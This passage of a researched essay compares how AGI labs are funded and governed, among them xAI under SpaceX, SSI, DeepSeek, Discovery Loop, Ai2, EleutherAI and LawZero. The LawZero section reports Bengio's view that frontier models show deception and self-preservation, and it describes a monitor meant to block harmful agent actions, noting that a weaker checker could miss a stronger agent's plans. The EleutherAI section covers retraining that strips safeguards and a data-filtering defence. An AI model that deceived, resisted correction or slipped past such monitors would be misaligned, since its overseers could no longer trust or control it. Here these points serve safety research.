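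In March 2025 xAI merged with X, the social network that Musk had bought as Twitter in 2022. Musk controlled both companies, which merged in an all-share deal. It valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after subtracting X's $12 billion of debt. xAI gained a steady supply of posts for training its chatbot, Grok, and a large audience for it. X's value had fallen since its investors paid $44 billion for it, and the merger gave them shares in an AI lab whose value was rising.

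The merger did little to pay for computers, because X was not nearly profitable enough. SpaceX acquired xAI as a wholly owned subsidiary in February 2026, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. Machine Heart's *Elon Musk Disbands xAI and Allocates 220,000 GPUs to Anthropic* puts the value of the combined company at $1.25 trillion. In May, SpaceX filed to sell shares to the public, and the filing gave the first detailed look at how its businesses fit together. The figures below are for 2025. Venture capitalist Tunguz compiled most of them, and the AI loss comes from Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*.

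| Business | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Capital spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starlink (satellite internet) | $11.4 billion | $4.4 billion profit | $4.2 billion |
| Rockets and other space work | $4.1 billion | $0.7 billion loss | $3.8 billion |
| AI, including X | $3.2 billion | $6.4 billion loss | $12.7 billion |

Starlink's profit was smaller than the loss on AI, even before counting the $12.7 billion the AI business spent on buildings and machines. Starlink also needed almost as much for its own equipment as it earned. SpaceX therefore had to pay for much of the AI work with savings, loans and share sales. Its cash fell from $24.75 billion to $15.85 billion in the first three months of 2026, a rate that would have used up the rest in just over five months.

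SpaceX mainly gave xAI better access to investors, because people who wanted to own part of the leading rocket company now had to finance an AI lab as well. The merger also had a technical rationale, as SpaceX planned to put data centres in orbit, but those would not cover xAI's costs in 2026.

### Musk's old plan, with a different company

Musk ended up with roughly the arrangement he proposed to OpenAI's founders in early 2018, when he wanted Tesla's profits to pay for their research. SpaceX took Tesla's place, and nobody at xAI could refuse. It also gave him more power than he sought in 2017, when he wanted 50% to 60% of OpenAI's planned company. He holds 85.1% of the votes in SpaceX, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). He is also its chief executive, chief technical officer and board chair, so he runs the AI work himself and no one can realistically overrule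 him.

By the spring of 2026, all of Musk's xAI co-founders had left. DIGITIMES reports that he admitted xAI was "not built right the first time around". On 6 May he said he was dissolving it as a separate company. Its models and X became a unit called SpaceXAI.

On the same day, Anthropic announced that it would use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. xAI had built it in 122 days to train Grok. Three months before the announcement, Musk had called Anthropic "evil". Analysts told Fortune (2026) that the deal had much less to do with Anthropic than with SpaceX's coming share sale, for which SpaceX needed a well-known customer. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, which is nearly five times what SpaceX's whole AI business took in during 2025.

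Renting a rival the machines built for its own lab probably did xAI's research little harm, even though it looks like a clear case of the parent putting its finances before AGI. The rent could also pay for a lot of that research. Musk explained that SpaceXAI had already moved its training to a newer data centre, Colossus 2. According to Tom's Hardware, the mixture of chips in Colossus 1 had made it inefficient for training Grok anyway. In August, xAI's best model still ranked ahead of Google's.

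The lease also gave Musk some influence over Anthropic. Willison quotes him reserving the right to take the computing power back, depending on what Anthropic's AI does. Anthropic's founders and trustees have divided the votes in their company, but those votes give them no control over Musk, a competitor who now supplies part of its computing power.

### Founder control and dispersed shareholders

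Zuckerberg holds about 61% of Meta's votes but owns roughly an eighth of its shares. Microsoft has no comparable shareholder. Its largest owners are fund managers with less than a tenth each, and its directors could dismiss Nadella. Alphabet falls between the two, because its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half the votes but leave Sundar Pichai to run the company.

A founder with a majority of the votes can spend on a distant goal for as long as he likes. Zuckerberg put tens of billions of dollars into virtual reality after 2021 while Meta's share price collapsed, and other shareholders could only sell or complain. An AGI effort that might lose money for a decade would be safer from cuts with a parent like that than with one whose chief executive has to satisfy fund managers.

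So far, though, dispersed shareholders have done little to restrain spending on AI. Microsoft's $115.9 billion is evidence of that, and so is Tesla, where Musk has no majority. In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders held an advisory vote on whether to invest in xAI. More voted for than against, but so many abstained that the result was unclear. Tesla still invested $2 billion two months later.

The difference shows in how the companies justify the work. Microsoft's managers talk about cost, customers and self-sufficiency, because they may have to defend the spending to shareholders who could replace the board. If building AGI ever conflicted with selling software, they would need a good reason to choose AGI, whereas Musk would not. SpaceX's official mission now includes a plan "to understand the true nature of the universe", which was xAI's stated purpose when it launched.

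But a majority of votes lets a founder act on his current opinion, which can change quickly. Zuckerberg supported LeCun's lab for over a decade and then put it under Wang within a few weeks. Musk rented Anthropic a supercomputer three months after calling it evil. The same control would let either of them stop a dangerous project overnight, at great cost to other shareholders, but nobody inside the company could make them do it. Microsoft's directors could at least remove a chief executive who refused, although shareholders elected them to oversee a software company.

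## Standalone labs that put research before products

A parent company can redirect a lab, as Meta did with LeCun's. Customers can do the same more slowly, by paying for some kinds of work and not others. Some founders have tried to avoid both by raising enough money to do research for years before they sell anything. LeCun now runs one such company, AMI Labs. It raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, four months after he founded it, according to *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research* (Stanciuc, 2026).

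Three other labs have tried to put research before products, each with different funding. Safe Superintelligence raised venture capital, DeepSeek relied on a hedge fund's profits, and Discovery Loop has venture capital and computers from Google.

### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after he voted to dismiss Altman. In June he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with the investor Daniel Gross and the researcher Daniel Levy. They wanted to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, and to sell nothing until they had built it. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (机器之心, 2026) describes the company as having one goal, one product and one roadmap. The founders wrote in their launch statement that this would keep safety and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

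The argument is that a lab that sells a chatbot has to keep it ahead of its rivals and use some of its computers to answer customers. A researcher there who wants three more months to look into a strange result is holding up a release that other people have promised, which doesn't happen at SSI because it has no release to hold up.

Sutskever also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that bigger labs spend much of their money on serving users, sales staff and product features. He argued that the gap between their pure research budgets and SSI's was therefore smaller than the gap in headline figures. This is only partly convincing, because Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, more than twice what it spent on serving users. SSI had raised about $1 billion by the end of that year.

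SSI nevertheless raised $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, with no revenue and no published research. By July 2026 it had raised more than $7 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). In August 2026 it had just over 50 employees in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv.

SSI reportedly turned down an offer from Meta to buy the company in 2025. Gross, who was then chief executive, left that summer to join Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Sutskever took over. Staying independent didn't stop Meta from hiring SSI's people, and a lab with no product or customers has little of value besides its people and their unpublished ideas.

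The plan has also become more flexible. In the Patel interview, Sutskever said SSI might release something before superintelligence, both because the work might take longer than he hoped and because he saw value in letting the world experience powerful AI as it develops. In August 2026, Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides had invested in SSI, said the company would release its first model that month. There was no public release in August, and none seems to have followed by early December.

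Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. The sourcing is vague, and most of the excitement about the model came from rumour or from people with a stake in SSI. Releasing a first model wouldn't prove that Sutskever had given in to investors, since he had already argued for gradual release on its merits. A regular release schedule and a sales team would be much better evidence that commercial pressure was influencing the lab.

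### DeepSeek and its hedge fund

In 2023, Liang Wenfeng started DeepSeek, an AGI lab in Hangzhou, with profits from High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund where he had made his money using computer models to pick trades. Because he funded the lab this way, he didn't have to persuade outside investors to be patient. He told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr that year that venture capital firms want products quickly because they eventually need to sell their stakes, which would make it hard for a lab that put research first to raise money from them.

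High-Flyer's money let DeepSeek give its best work away. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, under a licence that let anyone use, change or sell it. For a startup with impatient investors, this would have meant giving competitors its main asset. Liang thought openness earned respect and helped attract talented people, much as OpenAI's founders had in 2016. DeepSeek did charge developers to use the models it ran on its own computers, but it could keep prices very low because it didn't rely on that income.

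DeepSeek could also spend time on making models cheaper to train. It put the cost of the final training run for V3, the model R1 was built on, at about $5.6 million. DeepSeek pointed out that this figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, but it was still remarkably low.

The lab had little choice but to use chips sparingly. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before October 2022, when the United States restricted their sale to China. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the American rules. xAI used roughly fifty times as many chips for Grok. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

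In June 2026 DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round, raising around 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). The deal valued the company at about 400 billion yuan, according to one source cited in Jiang (2026), *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. Liang, the founder, supplied around 20 billion yuan himself. The largest outside backers were the technology company Tencent and the battery maker CATL, according to Dina (2026), *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*.

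At an online meeting before the deal closed, Liang reportedly told the new investors that DeepSeek would do anything that made its models more intelligent and had no interest in anything else.

Investors still wanted to put money into DeepSeek. It set out to raise another 50 billion yuan and, because of the demand, reportedly raised about 105.5 billion. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reported that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions took part. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reported that company records from November list the phone operators China Mobile and China Telecom among the investors and imply a valuation of about 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion).

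DeepSeek therefore had no outside investors for about three years, then took on dozens within six months. High-Flyer's profits could fund an unusually efficient lab, but apparently not one on the scale Liang now wants.

### Discovery Loop and Google

Jeff Dean left Google in August 2026, after 27 years, to start Discovery Loop. He took with him Sanjay Ghemawat, who had helped him build Google's early computing systems; Oriol Vinyals, a former co-lead of Gemini; and Quoc Le, a co-founder of Google Brain. The company builds AI agents that propose an experiment, run it, study the results and try again. It is starting with machine learning, and Dean hopes to move on to problems such as developing better medicines and making solar energy cheaper.

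Dean told The New York Times that outside a public company, "we might make decisions that are not necessarily in the company's purist financial interests" (quoted in Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*). Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation (PBC), so its directors have legal protection when they make such decisions.

I'm not sure the law held Dean back at Google, since Alphabet's directors could have defended long-range science as a long-term investment. A more likely obstacle was that Google needed its best researchers and computers for Gemini. Leaving frees Dean from those priorities, whatever legal form the new company takes.

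The PBC form would matter more if somebody tried to buy the lab. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, says in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) that Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. PBC directors could weigh the mission against the price, but they don't have to. Discovery Loop has not yet faced a choice that would require a large sacrifice.

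It has raised a lot of money for a company with 43 employees. On 2 December, Dean (2026) announced in *Our Seed Round* that the company had closed a $1.2 billion funding round led by the venture firms Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures. More than 200 individuals also invested, including LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks.

Google's involvement makes it harder to call the company independent. Alphabet is one of the investors, and Google will supply computing power for at least the first year, according to GeekWire. The two companies will also do joint research on machine learning systems, as Pichai told staff in his and Hassabis' memos. Google clearly benefits from the arrangement, because it was about to lose four of its most respected engineers and kept a share in whatever they build next.

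Google is also a competitor, because every frontier lab is trying to automate its own research. If Discovery Loop finds a much faster way to improve models, Google will want it and be well placed to ask for it. OpenAI had a similar relationship with Microsoft, which was its investor and cloud supplier and eventually became its rival.

Discovery Loop is less exposed than OpenAI was in 2023. It has no large customer base to keep online, and nobody has reported that Google has an exclusive right to supply it. Dean's team spent its first days writing its own software for storing data and scheduling experiments, which he says gives it "complete control" over where those experiments run. That should make it easier to move to another cloud, unless the team has tuned its work closely to Google's own chips. For now, Google could still slow the lab more effectively than any other shareholder could.

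### How long the money would last

None of the three labs publishes its spending, so estimating how long each could go without revenue requires assuming its costs. The table divides the money each has raised by three rates of spending. The first two are invented, and the third is Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's spending in the third quarter of 2026, about $10 billion.

| Lab | Money raised | At $500 million a year | At $5 billion a year | At Anthropic's rate |
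| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SSI | $7 billion | 14 years | 17 months | 9 weeks |
| DeepSeek | about $23 billion | 46 years | 4.6 years | 7 months |
| Discovery Loop | $1.2 billion | 29 months | 3 months | 11 days |

These figures overstate what SSI has left, because it has been spending since 2024. They may also understate what it raised, since it isn't clear whether the $7 billion includes a recent investment by Nvidia. The DeepSeek total covers only the company's two outside rounds, not High-Flyer's money or DeepSeek's own sales.

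A lab of fifty people thinking and running modest experiments can keep going for a very long time. This becomes harder if the experiments work, because the lab then has to test whether the results hold at a much larger scale.

In July 2026, Sutskever announced that SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up", and Nvidia agreed to invest and to give SSI access to its new Vera Rubin chips. SSI expects to have ten times as much computing power within 12 months, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). If SSI had been spending $300 million a year on computing (an invented figure), its $7 billion would have lasted about 23 years, but ten times the computing at the same price per chip would cut that to a little over two.

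Globes puts Nvidia's investment in SSI at about $5 billion and expects SSI to spend much of it on Nvidia's processors. If so, SSI has given up shares mostly in return for hardware. It would have the machines for one big attempt but little cash for another.

### Who could force a change

Investors probably couldn't outvote the founders at any of these labs. Investors in SSI's $2 billion round in 2025 bought about 6% of the company. Business Insider reported in August that Discovery Loop was discussing a valuation of around $10 billion. At that valuation, $1.2 billion would buy about 12%.

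Outsiders own a little under a quarter of DeepSeek, based on reported valuations. Chinese company law requires two-thirds of the votes to change a company's constitution, so outsiders couldn't block a change even if they all voted together. But investors in any of the three labs may have negotiated vetoes, and none of the labs has published its terms with investors.

Investors have more influence over the next round. SSI and Discovery Loop will need to raise more money if they keep growing, and investors who have seen no product can decline. Liang is better protected because he put in about 40% of DeepSeek's first round himself. He could probably keep a smaller DeepSeek going if the other investors lost patience.

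Suppliers could act sooner, since SSI depends on Nvidia's chips for its next stage and Discovery Loop relies on Google's cloud. Alphabet competes with both labs but is also an investor in them and in Anthropic.

The United States restricts which chips DeepSeek can buy, and after R1's success Chinese authorities encouraged it to use Huawei chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek's attempt to train on those chips had failed and delayed its next model. The Chinese government could influence the company without a shareholder vote, and the state-backed investors who joined in 2026 give the government another way to do so.

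### Whether a delay is worth having

One objection to this kind of lab is that patient investors and borrowed computers only postpone commercial pressure. The investors who valued SSI at $32 billion expect a return. For DeepSeek's latest backers to triple their money, the company would have to be worth about $275 billion, which is unlikely without very large sales. Yicai Global observed that market attention had already turned to whether DeepSeek could produce commercial results to match.

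In *Coming Soon* (2026), which announces a study of the older labs DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, the legal scholar Maroussia Lévesque concludes that structures meant to balance commercial ambition with wider responsibilities "cannot withstand financial pressure". Discovery Loop's PBC status is a weaker structure than OpenAI's or Anthropic's, and SSI relies mainly on Sutskever's determination.

But if a lab can delay the pressure for a few years and make a real discovery before it needs billions, it can sell a small stake at a high price, and its founders can keep choosing what to work on. DeepMind's founders needed computing power before they had much to show for their work, so they sold the whole company for $600 million. Nvidia invested in SSI after seeing its secret research, and Sutskever still runs the company. Liang waited until DeepSeek was famous, and investors then competed to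 give him money even as he told them he cared only about intelligence.

The delay helps much less if the research is merely good. A lab would then reach the expensive stage with no product, no revenue and nothing that its larger rivals lacked, and its founders would have to accept whatever terms they could get. SSI's strategy depends entirely on avoiding that outcome. Discovery Loop has been more cautious and is already sharing early results with a few companies that might become customers. It may need customers fairly soon, because Google has publicly committed to supplying its computers only until about August 2027.

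## Labs that stayed nonprofit

The Allen Institute for AI, EleutherAI and LawZero have remained nonprofits. They do serious research on advanced AI, but none has trained a frontier model. A charity can't sell shares, which is largely why OpenAI stopped being only a charity after a little over three years. Safe Superintelligence and Discovery Loop will probably have to sell more shares if their research goes well.

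### The Allen Institute for AI

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, set up the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle in 2014 and funded it until he died in 2018, when his estate took over. Tax filings in ProPublica's *The Allen Institute For Artificial Intelligence* show that its spending rose from $43.6 million in 2021 to $145.4 million in 2024, when donations and grants supplied 99% of its income.

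Ai2's spending more than tripled in three years. Few charities grow that fast, but Ai2 still fell behind. At the growth rate Cottier and colleagues found, the cost of a leading training run would have risen nearly fourteenfold over the same period.

Ai2's best-known work is Olmo, a family of language models that it calls fully open. Ai2 publishes the finished models along with their training data, code and checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through training. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so anyone can download the finished model, but DeepSeek does not release the training data.

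Because Ai2 publishes the examples its models are trained on, outsiders can look for the cause of a model's behaviour. In September 2026 Ai2 described how the research company Goodfire had studied Ai2's preference training, a stage in which a model learns from examples of better and worse answers. Goodfire traced unwanted behaviour back to individual examples and tested ways to fix it. Nobody outside DeepSeek could do the same with a DeepSeek model, because outsiders don't have its training examples.

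The Olmo models are much less impressive as competitors. Ai2 (2025) announced that Olmo 2 32B, released in March 2025, was the first fully open model to outperform OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. GPT-3.5 Turbo was about two years old by then, and GPT-4o mini was a small, cheap model. DeepSeek's R1, which rivalled OpenAI's best reasoning model at the time, had come out two months earlier. Olmo 3, released in November 2025, came top of Artificial Analysis's openness index, which measures how much a developer makes available rather than how capable its model is.

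Peter Clark, Ai2's interim chief executive, argued in an interview with Ai2 (2026) that its projects show "you can be open and still operate at the frontier". Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo's post-training (the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and reason), disagreed when he left in June. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, he wrote that the models were obviously far from the frontier, even compared with others of the same size. He thought fully open post-training methods were about as far behind as they had ever been and falling further back.

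Lambert is more convincing because he was admitting the limits of his own work. Clark's claim is easier to defend for research methods. In 2024, Lambert's team coined the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training a model on problems whose answers a program can check, and frontier labs now rely heavily on this kind of training.

### Ai2 loses its model builders

In March 2026 Ali Farhadi resigned as Ai2's chief executive to work on larger models, and soon joined Microsoft. Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led Olmo, went with him, as did Ranjay Krishna, who led Ai2's models for images and text, and the chief operating officer, Sophie Lebrecht.

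Ai2's board chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". He said the board had to consider whether trying to keep up was the best use of donations.

Ai2 had paid Farhadi about $2.1 million in 2024, so a charity can offer high salaries. It couldn't offer him Microsoft's computers.

Most of Ai2's money now comes from the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation created on Allen's instructions. People familiar with the matter told GeekWire that the fund was replacing Ai2's general annual funding with grants for specific proposals, and would probably favour practical uses of AI over building open models. A spokesperson for the fund said that Ai2's mission had not changed and that the fund was still developing its strategy.

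The fund wants no profit from Ai2, but it can still redirect the lab's work, much as Google did with DeepMind. Its reported preference also makes sense given what it can afford. If it spent 5% of its $3.1 billion in assets each year, it would have $155 million for everything it supports, barely more than Ai2 alone spent in 2024. The full $3.1 billion would pay for about four weeks of computing at Anthropic's spending rate in the third quarter of 2026.

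Ai2 has found other backers. In August 2025, it announced $75 million from the US National Science Foundation and $77 million from Nvidia for a five-year project to build open models for science. The project's first computers came online in May 2026, according to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026). In November, Google gave about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to turn one of its weather models into an open tool for projecting climate change over the next five to 50 years, as Bishop (2026) reported in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*. Ai2 now depends less on Allen's money, but Nvidia sells chips to frontier labs and Google owns one.

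Ai2 still develops language models. In October it released software for training large mixture-of-experts models, which reduce computation by using only part of the network for each piece of text. Its more modest releases in the week of 30 November included Olmicro, a set of five models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). *Introducing DR Tulu 2* presented a research agent with 4 billion parameters the same week. Clark was still interim chief executive in late August, according to AI Engineer's *Allen Institute for AI (Ai2); Interconnects.ai*.

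### EleutherAI and donated computers

EleutherAI started in July 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat platform Discord. OpenAI had just announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, and was selling access to it without letting anyone download it. The volunteers wanted to build an open equivalent, but they had no budget or computers.

Companies with spare machines had reason to help EleutherAI, because an open model was good publicity and a useful test of the hardware. Google lent the group its AI chips through a programme for researchers, and members used them to train GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, in 2021. CoreWeave, then a small cloud company, provided 96 Nvidia A100 chips to train GPT-NeoX-20B.

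GPT-NeoX-20B, which EleutherAI released in February 2022, was then the largest language model of its kind that anyone could freely download. It was about a ninth the size of GPT-3, which had come out nearly two years earlier. A company might lend volunteers 96 chips for a few months, but it would want something substantial in return for lending thousands.

In early 2023 EleutherAI became a nonprofit institute, with backing from companies including Stability AI, Hugging Face and Canva. This let it employ people full time. It also moved away from training ever larger models because, it said, many more organisations were now training and releasing them. Meta had just released the first Llama to researchers, so another open model would have added less than it did in 2021. EleutherAI probably couldn't have kept up anyway, but the change would have made sense even if it could have.

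Its next major project was Pythia, a set of 16 models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained them on nearly the same data in the same order and saved 154 checkpoints of each. Researchers can use these to find out when a model first learns a fact, or whether larger models learn it sooner. A single huge model would be less useful for this because researchers would have nothing to compare it with.

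EleutherAI also maintains a widely used program for running standard tests on language models, so that researchers can compare scores fairly. Its work on training data has been more controversial, because its first large dataset, the Pile, contained a collection of pirated books. Authors could discover this because EleutherAI had published the dataset's contents. Pirated books are harder to detect when a lab keeps its data secret. In June 2025 EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of text that is openly licensed or in the public domain.

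In August 2025 EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute published an experiment on making open models safer. Anyone who downloads an open model can retrain it, which often removes its safeguards. So the researchers filtered information about biological weapons out of the data before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models knew much less about the subject, and the researchers could not easily teach it to them by retraining them on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. But the models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. The experiment required training models from scratch, which was affordable because the models were small.

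Pythia was still a reference point in November 2026, when Ai2 presented Olmicro as an update to it. Language models had changed a lot since 2023, and researchers needed a newer set to study.

### LawZero

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025. According to The Decoder, he believed that frontier models were already showing signs of deception and self-preservation, and he doubted that commercial labs such as OpenAI would keep to their original missions. LawZero said it chose nonprofit status to be "insulated from market and government pressures".

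LawZero started with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and Open Philanthropy (Waters, 2025, *Nonprofit LawZero to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI*). It later received a major grant from the Gates Foundation, according to The Logic.

LawZero is building what it calls Scientist AI, a system that predicts and explains but doesn't act and has no goals of its own. It could be used to check AI agents. For example, if an agent planned to delete files from a hospital's computer, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that this would cause serious harm, and a separate program would block the deletion if the estimate exceeded the hospital's limit.

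This only works if the system gives honest estimates and understands what the agent is doing. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a paper in July that addresses the first requirement with a mathematical framework and a formal safety case. Bengio had told Fortune (2026) in January that his research had made him more optimistic "by a big margin". But LawZero still has to show that a large model trained on real data would satisfy the assumptions the safety case depends on.

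A weak checker could miss a harmful plan by a much more capable agent, so Scientist AI may have to improve as quickly as the models it checks, which would be expensive.

In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to C$300 million, according to LawZero (2026). BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that the lab will use the money to hire researchers, open an office in Berlin and secure its own computing capacity in Canada.

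LawZero wanted to avoid government pressure, but 15 months after its launch two governments had promised it about seven times its initial funding. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the investment would help ensure the next generation of AI was built "safely, responsibly, and on Canadian terms". Those aims are compatible for now, but they might not be if Canada came to want a powerful national model more than a cautious one. Having two government funders should help a little, since neither can cut off all the money alone.

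### Their budgets against a frontier training run

Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's final training run cost about $40 million. Poleg's chart shows that the most expensive run up to July 2026 cost roughly ten times as much. The table therefore uses $400 million as the current cost of a frontier run and adds $1 billion as a possible near-future cost. The last column shows how long each sum would cover Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, which is nearly $10 billion a quarter.

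| Lab | Money compared | Share of a $400 million run | Share of a $1 billion run | Time at Anthropic's rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ai2 | $145.4 million, all its spending in 2024 | 36% | 15% | 32 hours |
| LawZero | about $215 million, the most Canada and Germany will give | 54% | 22% | 47 hours |
| EleutherAI | about $540,000, the computing behind Pythia | 0.1% | 0.05% | 7 minutes |

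The LawZero figure assumes that a Canadian dollar is worth 72 US cents. If LawZero spread the money over five years, it would have $43 million a year, or 11% of a $400 million training run. EleutherAI has relied so much on donated machines that its cash budget would be a poor guide. The table instead uses the cost of the roughly 270,000 chip-hours that Pythia's 16 models needed, at an assumed $2 an hour.

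Ai2 can't spend most of its budget on a frontier training run, so it is further from affording one than it looks. In 2022, about 57% of its spending went to staff pay. If the proportion was the same in 2024, Ai2 had about $63 million for everything else, or 16% of the cost of a $400 million run. It would also need to fund the experiments that come before the final run, which at a lab like OpenAI cost far more than the run itself.

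The comparison in the last column is too harsh, because Anthropic's spending includes the cost of serving millions of customers, which a charity could avoid. But even a charity that only did research would need billions of dollars a year to work at the frontier.

### Whether this counts as pursuing AGI

Ai2 and EleutherAI study how models learn, publish data and tools, and apply models to particular problems. They are not trying to be the first to build AGI. If both closed, frontier labs would probably reach AGI at about the same time, but outsiders would understand much less about how these systems work.

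Lambert makes a good case that open research matters even when it lags behind what companies have built, because it gives people the language they use to understand AI and trains the next generation of researchers. According to AI Engineer, by August 2026 people had downloaded Ai2's models and data from Hugging Face over 50 million times in just over two years, which suggests that many of them find the work useful.

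It is harder to say whether LawZero is building AGI. If its Scientist AI could judge the plans of the most capable agents in every field, it might well match people across most intellectual work. It still wouldn't be AGI under OpenAI's Charter, which limits the term to "highly autonomous systems". Bengio is trying to get much of the intelligence without the autonomy, so LawZero may be pursuing an alternative to the AGI that other labs have in mind.

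Staying behind the frontier also makes full openness easier to defend. If Ai2 ever trained a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it would have to choose between honouring its commitment to openness and keeping a dangerous tool away from criminals.

### How a charity might catch up

Cheaper training is the most obvious hope for charities. DeepSeek's final run for V3 cost $5.6 million, less than 4% of what Ai2 spent in 2024, so a charity could afford many runs at that price. But frontier labs can use the same savings to train something better, so cheaper methods help a charity match last year's models without necessarily bringing it closer to this year's. They would help more if progress at the frontier slowed, or if a charity found a better method and kept it secret, which Ai2 would be reluctant to do.

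Governments could also provide the computers. The NSF and Nvidia's $152 million for Ai2 is far too little, equal to about 34 hours of Anthropic's spending, but a group of rich countries could afford a $38 billion data centre if they considered it important enough. They would probably want a say in how the lab used it. The charity would then answer to ministers, whom voters can at least replace, instead of investors.

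Very large donors are the remaining possible source of funding, and one charity, the OpenAI Foundation, is already rich enough to fund a frontier lab. Its $167 billion in assets at the end of 2025 would cover Anthropic's computing costs at their recent rate for about four years. But nearly all of those assets are its stake in OpenAI, so the Foundation would have to sell much of that stake to fund another lab.

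## How competition between labs pushes the choice

Ai2 fell behind even as its budget grew, because its rivals were spending billions. How much money a lab needs depends largely on how much other labs have, so competition helps determine which legal forms are workable. Competition also raises the pay researchers can ask for and leads people who distrust the leading lab to start new labs.

### Raising money against rivals

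Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion before its November listing and held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to S-1 figures reported by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Financing brought in $110.8 billion in the first half of that year. Its compute commitments came to about $800 billion. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives a smaller figure, a "$441 billion asterisk", presumably because the two totals count different contracts.

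OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so its figures come from press reports and leaked presentations. It spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). In February 2026 it gave investors a compute target of $600 billion, which had risen to $856 billion by July, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). Higher computing prices cannot explain all of that 43% increase. OpenAI may have expected more customers, but it was also planning to compete with a rival that had made commitments of a similar size.

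A lab that is allowed to sell shares may still not find enough buyers. In September OpenAI wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. After investors showed less interest than it had expected, it cut this to no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and moved its stock market listing to the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026)). It has reportedly raised the first $11 billion (Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026)), which would last about three months if OpenAI spends $45 billion in cash in 2026, as it expects to (Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026)). Anthropic's share offering in the same month was more than seven times as large.

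The gap between these companies and the nonprofits is far wider.

| Lab | Form | Money raised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, before listing | Public benefit corporation | $141.1 billion |
| DeepSeek | Private company | about $23 billion, all in 2026 |
| Safe Superintelligence | Private company | more than $7 billion |
| Discovery Loop | Public benefit corporation | $1.2 billion |
| LawZero | Nonprofit | up to about $245 million, mostly government promises |
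| OpenAI, before 2019 | Nonprofit | about $135 million |

A nonprofit can sell a product, but one in Anthropic's position would have needed donors or lenders to cover its early losses. In the first quarter of 2025 Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue, with no certainty that the gap would ever close. By the second quarter of 2026 the figure was 48 cents. Customers were then paying for the company's computing, and it still held all but about $9 billion of what it had raised, so perhaps a nonprofit could have managed without investors once its revenue had grown. But suppliers would be reluctant to sign contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars with a lab that had no reserves.

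### Bidding for researchers

OpenAI had to raise its pay before it had done any research. On 11 December 2015, the day of its launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to the whole team. The next day, OpenAI raised each founding member's salary from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked them to promise personally to ignore other offers. For a team of ten, the raises would have cost $1 million a year, which a charity with rich donors could afford.

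OpenAI found it harder to match what rivals paid in shares. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a list Brockman sent Musk in February 2016 of what OpenAI was competing with.

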